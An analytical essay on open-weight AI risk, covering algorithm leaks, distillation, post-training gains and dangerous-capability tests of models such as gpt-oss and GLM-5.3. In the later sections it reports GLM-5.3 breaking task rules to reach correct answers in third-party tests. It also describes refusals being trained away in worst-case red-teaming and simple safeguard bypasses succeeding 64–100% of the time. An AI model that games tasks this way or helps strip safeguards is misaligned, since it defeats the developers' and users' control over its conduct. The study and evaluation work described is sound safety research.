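*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's methods. The experts consulted for it rated recruiting insiders, and exploiting careless staff or weak procedures, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. A valuable idea may take only a sentence or two to explain, so an employee can give it away in a conference talk or over dinner.

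The report sets out five levels of protection, one for each grade of attacker. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds formal data classification, programmes to detect disloyal insiders and separated networks. Staff at levels 4 and 5 would work in isolated facilities after government-standard vetting, with limits on travel and communication. Fewer people know the whole of any method at each higher level, which protects the method but slows research because colleagues can no longer talk freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on expert judgement and earlier literature rather than a count of actual leaks, so they can list possible leak routes but not how often each is used.

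They also point out that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it. Every open-weight release therefore discloses some of its developer's research, even without an accompanying paper.

Rivals can also copy what a model does without learning how its developer trained it. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee chairs behind the report want restrictions on Chinese models, so they may overstate how much. If they are broadly right, part of today's imitation comes from distillation and would continue even if no training methods leaked.

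### Are algorithms the main moat?

Plan A treats better algorithms as a company's main protection against competitors. Evidence from the leading American companies gives little support to this view. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's next model held the record alone. All three companies guard their methods, but none has kept a long lead over the other two. Their secrets may still protect all three against other competitors.

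Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, being 4.3 months ahead in ideas is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute. At Romeo Dean's tenfold yearly rate, it is equivalent to about 2.3 times as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, or about seven times as much to the United States. By this rough measure, the American advantage in chips is larger than a lead of a few months in ideas.

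Yet followers with less compute have reached the level the leaders had half a year before. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as well, at 148.2 against 150.0. Better algorithms would explain a 1.6- to 3-fold saving over those months. The rest could come from distillation, training toward the tests, or an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Catching up evidently takes much less compute than leading, so a leader stays ahead mainly by continuing to advance, and compute helps it do so.

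The advantage a company gets from data and staff is harder to separate from the advantage it gets from ideas. No public source measures how much a company gains from its practice problems or its records of how customers use a model. Staff who leave take ideas with them, but also skills that no paper contains. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, seven years after the paper had made the idea available to everyone.

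First movers seem to have kept their customers longer than any technical lead. Anthropic's sales had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, while CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 at $105 million. The periods differ, but Anthropic's figure is more than 600 times larger, a much wider gap than the test scores would suggest. This advantage may be weaker than it looks, because Cloutier and colleagues also think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. The House report found that American firms were already turning to Chinese models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance.

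A commenter on Plan A thinks that most AI advances came from researchers giving their discoveries away. This is right about the foundations, and the transformer and DeepSeek's scoring rule are both examples. The claim fits the period since 2023 less well, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models without publishing a recipe and somebody else published one. It is also hard to test, because advances that stayed secret don't appear in the public record. Any count of known discoveries will therefore overstate the share that companies gave away.

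The record can't show how the same discovery would have fared under the opposite policy. Companies choose what to publish, and presumably publish most readily the methods that are worth little to them or that rivals already have. Quick imitation after publication may therefore be due as much to that choice as to the publication itself. The lags also cover only finished models, not methods that companies are still testing.

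If rivals catch up in five months even under secrecy, the earlier example of a discovery worth 10 million dollars a month changes. A 50-million-dollar project would only break even, before counting any customers it wins. Publication could then take away less profit than the twelve-month example implied, but even a small reduction could stop the project. Nobody knows how quickly a well-equipped rival could use a method it reads about on the day of discovery, because leading companies have never all published at once while competing for revenue on today's scale.

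## Experiments on how much new techniques improve an existing model

Someone who has only a downloaded model can benefit from a published method only if it works on existing weights. Researchers often test this, usually for reasons unrelated to danger, by applying a newer technique to an open model and comparing its scores before and after.

### Measuring a technique in compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics exam and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts the improvement from each technique into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

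To calculate the gain from a technique, researchers apply it to a model trained with compute C and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that score, often from a trend line. The gain is C′/C. In one example, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher on a set of mathematics problems. A better way of training the program that picks out correct solutions added 8 points. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, the gain is 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8.

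Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
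| Writing 100 solutions and letting a second model choose | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on mathematics, about 5 on broader science tests | 10% | Unchanged |

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have favoured tests that made a method look good. The measure is also unreliable where extra compute barely improves the score. On one mathematics test, their trend line gives a gain of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with majority voting, and they acknowledge that some of these figures look implausible.

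The cost estimates are more reliable. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model like GPT-4, whose training compute cost about $50 million, fine-tuning would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000.

Epoch AI's later *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from GPT-4o to o1, and from a similar change at Anthropic, at about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Only about a tenth of the tests showed no improvement, so reasoning training is more notable for how widely it helps than for the size of the gain.

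Longer thinking made Anthropic's model write 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. That is very expensive for a company with millions of customers, but one person with a few dangerous questions could afford it.

### New methods on older models

DeepSeek ran the best-known test of this kind in January 2025. Along with R1, it released fine-tuned versions of six older open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It had trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning model. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, then four months old, reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam after this fine-tuning. The ordinary version scores between 17% and 27%, depending on who tests it. A fine-tuned version with only 7 billion weights reached 55.5%, far above GPT-4o's score.

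DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight model, which scored 47% after more than 10,000 training steps. Copying a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked much better than having the smaller model find good reasoning for itself, and took less compute.

Within weeks, two groups showed that far fewer examples could be enough. For the s1 study, a Stanford-led team chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and had a Google reasoning model write the solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent. The model's AIME score rose from 8 of 30 questions (26.7%) to 15 (50%). The team then added the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped, which often made it check its work, and the score rose to 17 (56.7%).

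The LIMO study, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used 817 examples and the same starting model, and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two studies' scores for the starting model differ by about three questions, which shows how rough a measure such a short exam is.

LIMO also fine-tuned an earlier model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples, and it scored about 10%. The paper attributes the difference to the newer model's main training, which included much more mathematics. This matters for older open-weight models because a technique that needs few resources may do little for a model that learned too little in its main training.

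Alibaba's main training run for the newer model took about 3.5×10^24 operations, judging by the model's size and the amount of training text. The s1 fine-tuning used less than a hundred-thousandth of that, but this comparison leaves out the stronger model that generated the solutions. Under total research transparency, the public could request similar material from the research campuses.

Recent open models already include reasoning training, so the same techniques have less to add. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes training the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning on 2,699 coding tasks. The share of real software problems it could fix on the SWE-bench Verified test rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. Those scores come from one scaffold, the program that connects the model to files and tools. With another scaffold, the model scored 57.2% before this training. Changing the scaffold therefore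 affected the score about as much as the training did, and anyone can download a scaffold for free.

Fine-tuning also takes skill, which AI agents may soon supply. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents tried to improve base models, which have had only their main training. The best agent raised the score for calling other software in the right format from 1.5% to 75.9%. The models still scored only about 5% on the AIME 2025 math exam, and nearly all of them did worse than random guessing on graduate-level science questions. The agents were mostly good at teaching format. These results date from March 2026, and newer agents can presumably do better.

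### New abilities or latent ones

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, so some researchers think it only brings out abilities the model already has. If they are right, there is a limit to what a released model can be trained to do, and testers could estimate it by letting the model try each problem many times. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, testers can't use today's tests to estimate the most that a method discovered in 2028 might improve the model.

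The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

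Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it could solve from another set, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model produce its good solutions more often and lose some of its rare ones, but they found that distillation could teach a model reasoning it didn't have before.

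Nvidia researchers replied in May 2025 with ProRL, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. This took about 16,000 hours of H100 time, more than 2,000 times as much as s1 used. The model's AIME score rose from 28.5% to 48.1%, and it learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model never solved however often it tried. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. This is good evidence that longer training can add new abilities, though a very small model has more left to learn than a large one.

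Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a falling score over many attempts can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the first-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

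They then trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its score with 256 attempts on hard tests rose above the original model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that a method for protecting borderline problems got most of its advantage from preserving the model's ability to solve problems the original could solve, although the evidence comes from one family of models.

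Ordinary reinforcement learning also teaches a model nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. DeepSeek's scoring rule compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so in that case every attempt scores zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could do. They fine-tuned that model on the solutions before starting reinforcement learning, and did the whole procedure three times.

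The new technique raised the 256-attempt score by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five open models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. One of the five was Llama 3.1, which Meta had released almost two years earlier. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter feared, since the technique raised the apparent limit of what models can do when nobody can recall those models. But the test covered only mathematics, and the method needed a little help from a stronger model.

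Evidence from inside the models is weaker. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-weight model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Its internal response to planted arithmetic mistakes hardly changed, while its internal state at the final answer changed a lot. They take this as a sign that training improves how the model picks an answer but does not change its reasoning. However, at the first stage they tested, the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, so it had little left to learn.

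*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the latent view, on the grounds that weights change in nearly a straight line during training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that seem to appear only during reinforcement learning. Several of these features respond to stock phrases, such as the one that announces a final answer, so they could as easily reflect a new way of presenting solutions as a new ability to find them.

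*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improvements in small steps can add up to a new ability, so both sides may be partly right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so a tester who allows 256 attempts will almost certainly see only failures. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 12% of the time, even though training has only improved steps it could already do.

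Testing with many attempts can therefore give a useful ceiling for short problems but not for long ones, although some limit probably remains. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the original model already has a reasonable chance of producing the right kind of answer.

Bringing out a latent ability can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose a model gives a correct answer once in 256 attempts. Someone attacking a computer system can try all 256 answers and keep the one that works, but someone following a laboratory procedure can't easily tell which answer is right, so the ability is almost useless to them until training makes it reliable. Distillation further weakens the idea that a model's abilities have a fixed limit, because the limit then depends partly on the best available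 teacher model, and teacher models keep improving.

### Two techniques and an assumed danger threshold

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model trained with 5×10^24 operations, a little more than the Qwen2.5 model above. Researchers later publish two techniques with compute-equivalent gains of 5 and 10. If the gains multiply, the model with both techniques performs like one trained with 50 times as much compute, or 2.5×10^26 operations. Nobody has established how much compute makes a model dangerous, but if the threshold were the equivalent of 10^26 operations, the improved model would be at 2.5 times the threshold.

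Gains from different techniques usually overlap. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain to be much lower than the product of the individual gains, though they had too little data to measure it. In one coding system they reviewed, researchers added six techniques one after another, and three of them slightly lowered the score.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the gains from several improvements to main training runs overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold, about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. The same overlap would reduce a predicted 50-fold gain to about 14-fold.

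| How the two techniques combine | Combined gain | Equivalent training compute | Position relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains multiply | 50 | 2.5×10^26 | 2.5 times the threshold |
| Gains overlap by a third | 14 | 7×10^25 | About 30% below |
| The weaker technique adds nothing | 10 | 5×10^25 | Half the threshold |

Here, the overlap alone determines whether the model becomes dangerous, and nobody has measured overlap properly for post-training techniques. Overlap may also only delay the problem. In the middle case, a third technique that added a factor of just 1.5 would take the model over the threshold. But if the developer had already used the stronger technique before release, only the factor of 5 would be left, and the model would reach a quarter of the threshold.

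Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, meaning that precautions begin before a model reaches the dangerous level. A developer who allowed for a later 50-fold gain would start taking precautions at 2×10^24 operations and would not have released this model without them. One who allowed for a 14-fold gain would start at about 7×10^24 and would have released it without precautions. A buffer helps with decisions about new releases, but it comes too late for models already in circulation.

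The single scale also makes the danger look easier to calculate than it is. A gain of 10 on mathematics may translate into much less help in a biology laboratory, so researchers also test fine-tuned models directly on dangerous tasks.

### Whether published algorithms help people with little compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements. Together, these improvements gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

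Most of the missing efficiency seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs gives the transformer about a 350-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the study could reconstruct, close to the 90% that a commenter on Plan A suggested.

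For someone training a very small model, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over a decade, which is less than the improvement from better chips. This supports the hope in Plan A that regulators can favour algorithms that are useless without a large data centre. But the evidence involves a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and the study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

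The finding is also much less reassuring about people who download open-weight models than about people who train their own. Someone who downloads a large model benefits from the developer's compute without paying for it. A technique that works only on large models will work on that one, if the user can afford to run it. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often gain more from post-training enhancements, so the strongest open models may improve the most.

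*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. With T at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that companies found algorithms that work at large scale because they were building larger and larger models. Researchers with few chips might have found methods that work at small scale if they had been looking for them. Total research transparency would give many more of these researchers access to frontier research and so a better chance to adapt it.

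*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with modest budgets can eventually catch up as long as the whole field shares some progress, but that they will do so more slowly if leading companies keep their best methods secret. Publishing those methods would remove that obstacle.

Other measures suggest much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 60 a year, compared with about 2.1 in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The two studies measure different things. MIRI counts whichever model reaches a level with the least training compute, so better data and distillation can contribute to the result.

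Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks data explains much of the progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat, a drop by a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents these numbers as a plausibility check.

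If the breakdown is roughly right, people with little compute gain more from a good dataset than from any one algorithm. Plan A would keep most of the companies' training data secret, which would limit how much these people could gain from the published research.

### The case for a breakthrough on modest hardware

Byrnes also argues that the most dangerous discovery may not involve language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, will. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, because people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets with a brain whose design hasn't changed since prehistoric times.

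Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system of this kind from scratch. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives some of the reasoning, using the brain's computation as an upper bound. Once someone found the algorithm, tens of thousands of people and groups could use it. Byrnes thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

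The history of the transformer gives this argument mixed support. Its inventors trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days, so a small experiment can produce a major discovery. But its greatest benefits appeared only after companies had used far more compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a discovery may look modest in small experiments, so a researcher with one graphics card might overlook it. Byrnes would answer that the past behaviour of language models is weak evidence about how a completely different algorithm would behave.

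A common objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but replies that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. Others expect language models to discover the algorithm themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected the models to be at most helpful tools in the search, and was more concerned with what would happen once someone found the algorithm.

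A commenter who has worked on models of the brain expects human-level AI to be something in between, a language model with some extra parts. Existing weights would then matter a great deal, because people could add the published parts to models they had already downloaded. If Byrnes is right, old open-weight models hardly matter, since anyone could train the new system from scratch.

Byrnes's scenario rests mostly on a disputed reading of neuroscience, and nobody has built a system that demonstrates it. But if it is right, it would be a serious problem for Plan A. Academics already publish small experiments on new kinds of AI, and total research transparency would add the companies' own experiments, including failed ones, so others would know which approaches to avoid. Regulators could ban a promising line of research on the guarded campuses, but they would have no practical way to stop people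 from continuing it on a gaming computer.

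## Tests of whether fine-tuned open-weight models reach dangerous levels

AI companies have tried to define in advance the point at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI has also fine-tuned one of its own models for harmful tasks to see how close the model could get to that point.

### How developers decide what counts as dangerous

OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The help must go beyond what they could get without the model, for example from a search engine. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit today's attackers, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network without human help.

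When a closed model reaches High, OpenAI adds safeguards such as filtering requests and monitoring for suspicious users, but these don't work once people have downloaded a model's weights. For an open-weight model, High is therefore close to the limit of what a developer can responsibly release.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that three companies approached their biology thresholds within a few months of each other in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that a revised Gemini might reach its threshold for giving novices harmful help within months. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having reached its High threshold. The companies took precautions because they could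 no longer confidently say that a novice would fail even with a model's help, though none had shown that a novice could succeed.

Government institutes mostly avoid setting a single threshold for danger. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute grades short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to more than ten years as an expert. The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. CAISI compares new models with older ones. These results show which closed model an open one resembles, but not how dangerous the developer thought that closed model was.

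There is no common standard for when a model is safe enough to release openly. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the version the developer released. An attacker can train the refusals away, then train the model further in a dangerous field, connect it to better tools and let it try many times. A useful test has to do the same and measure what the resulting model can do.

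Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test before gpt-oss was released in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's best internal methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology with access to a web browser and the other on hacking competitions with access to a computer terminal.

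They compared the biology version of gpt-oss with human experts, with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On four internal tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

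The version fine-tuned for hacking hardly improved, with scores on professional-level competition puzzles staying within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private on a copy of some software, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert its owner.

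OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model. The hacking result was fairly reassuring at the time. The biology result was less reassuring, because the altered model performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and by July the company was treating a newer model as High. The margin in biology was therefore about three months of progress at OpenAI.

The decision also relied partly on comparison with other open models, since gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass this comparison and the series can still end up above the threshold.

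The tests may also have missed some of what an attacker could do. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try adding large amounts of new text to the model's main training. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so the rival open models were presumably more capable than their scores suggested.

### Where the leading open-weight models stand in 2026

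A year later, however, an open-weight model had probably reached OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity, by the standard OpenAI applied in February 2026. AISI found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released in February, on short hacking tasks at all four levels of difficulty. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack.

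The evidence from longer attacks is weaker. In a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders watching, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. But a full-length attempt cost roughly $46, so a well-funded attacker could afford hundreds.

ExploitBench gives a more detailed comparison, using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and several closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2% in the same assessment. The score for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, comes from the company itself (*Chinese AI Giant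 Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | NIST |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Top American models, July 2026 | Closed | 76.2% on average | Shen |

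Z.ai and CAISI used different test setups, so a gap of a few points between their figures means little. However, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Although this finding comes from a competitor, it is plausible because AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested.

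High scores can exaggerate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke the rules in other tasks to get the right answer. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a common test, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym does not measure the ability to find new flaws. When the test's designers looked for new flaws, people confirmed only 9 from 759 software crashes.

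Tests on real software are less open to such doubts. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The same skill is also useful for defense. Z.ai and its partners used the model to look for flaws in software and reported 2,436 verified ones in 269 projects.

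OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further for attack before testing it, but neither government institute did this with the open models it tested, so the scores are a lower bound on what those models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, though this probably made little difference for hacking, since the model never refused in the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to check.

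Biology is harder to assess. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. Overall, it rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, five months after OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology. GLM-5.2 also scored 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science, within two points of Mythos Preview. A version without refusals could well be above High, but this is an inference, because general science questions are a poor substitute for a proper biology test.

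Closed models have since passed a harder test than *The Last Ones*, the simulated network that stopped GLM-5.2. The institute's newer Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. If open models stay six or seven months behind, as Barry estimates, one of them could have this ability by about the middle of 2027, unless something like Plan A's ban on new releases comes first.

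### One base model, two months apart

GLM-5.3 is also the best available evidence of how much further training can improve a model after its main training run. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it uses the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

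The company says the ExploitBench score more than doubled in those two months. Japan's AI Safety Institute separately tested the ability to write attack code and also found that it had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Someone who tested GLM-5.2 in June and assumed its score was near the limit for that base model would have been badly wrong by August.

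The improvement came from more training of a familiar kind. The June model evidently had a lot of room to improve through known methods alone, and undiscovered techniques might improve it further. This makes it hard to argue that the open models now in circulation are close to their limits.

But an ordinary user could not have done this. Z.ai had its own chips, staff and practice environments, and training a model of this size is expensive. Total research transparency would remove some of these obstacles, but it would not provide the chips. One well-funded group could still do the work for everyone else.

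The size of the gain also depends on the test. On Barry's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of early 2026. AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2 at roughly that level, so the extra training may have improved exploit-building much more than other skills.

### Safeguards built into the weights

If developers could make a model permanently bad at dangerous tasks, later techniques would matter less. Most attempts have trained a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge. These safeguards tend to fail within a few hundred steps of further training, often far fewer, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

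O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then decided which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

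The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On the hardest version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this at least ten times longer than models with the best earlier safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid some of those earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

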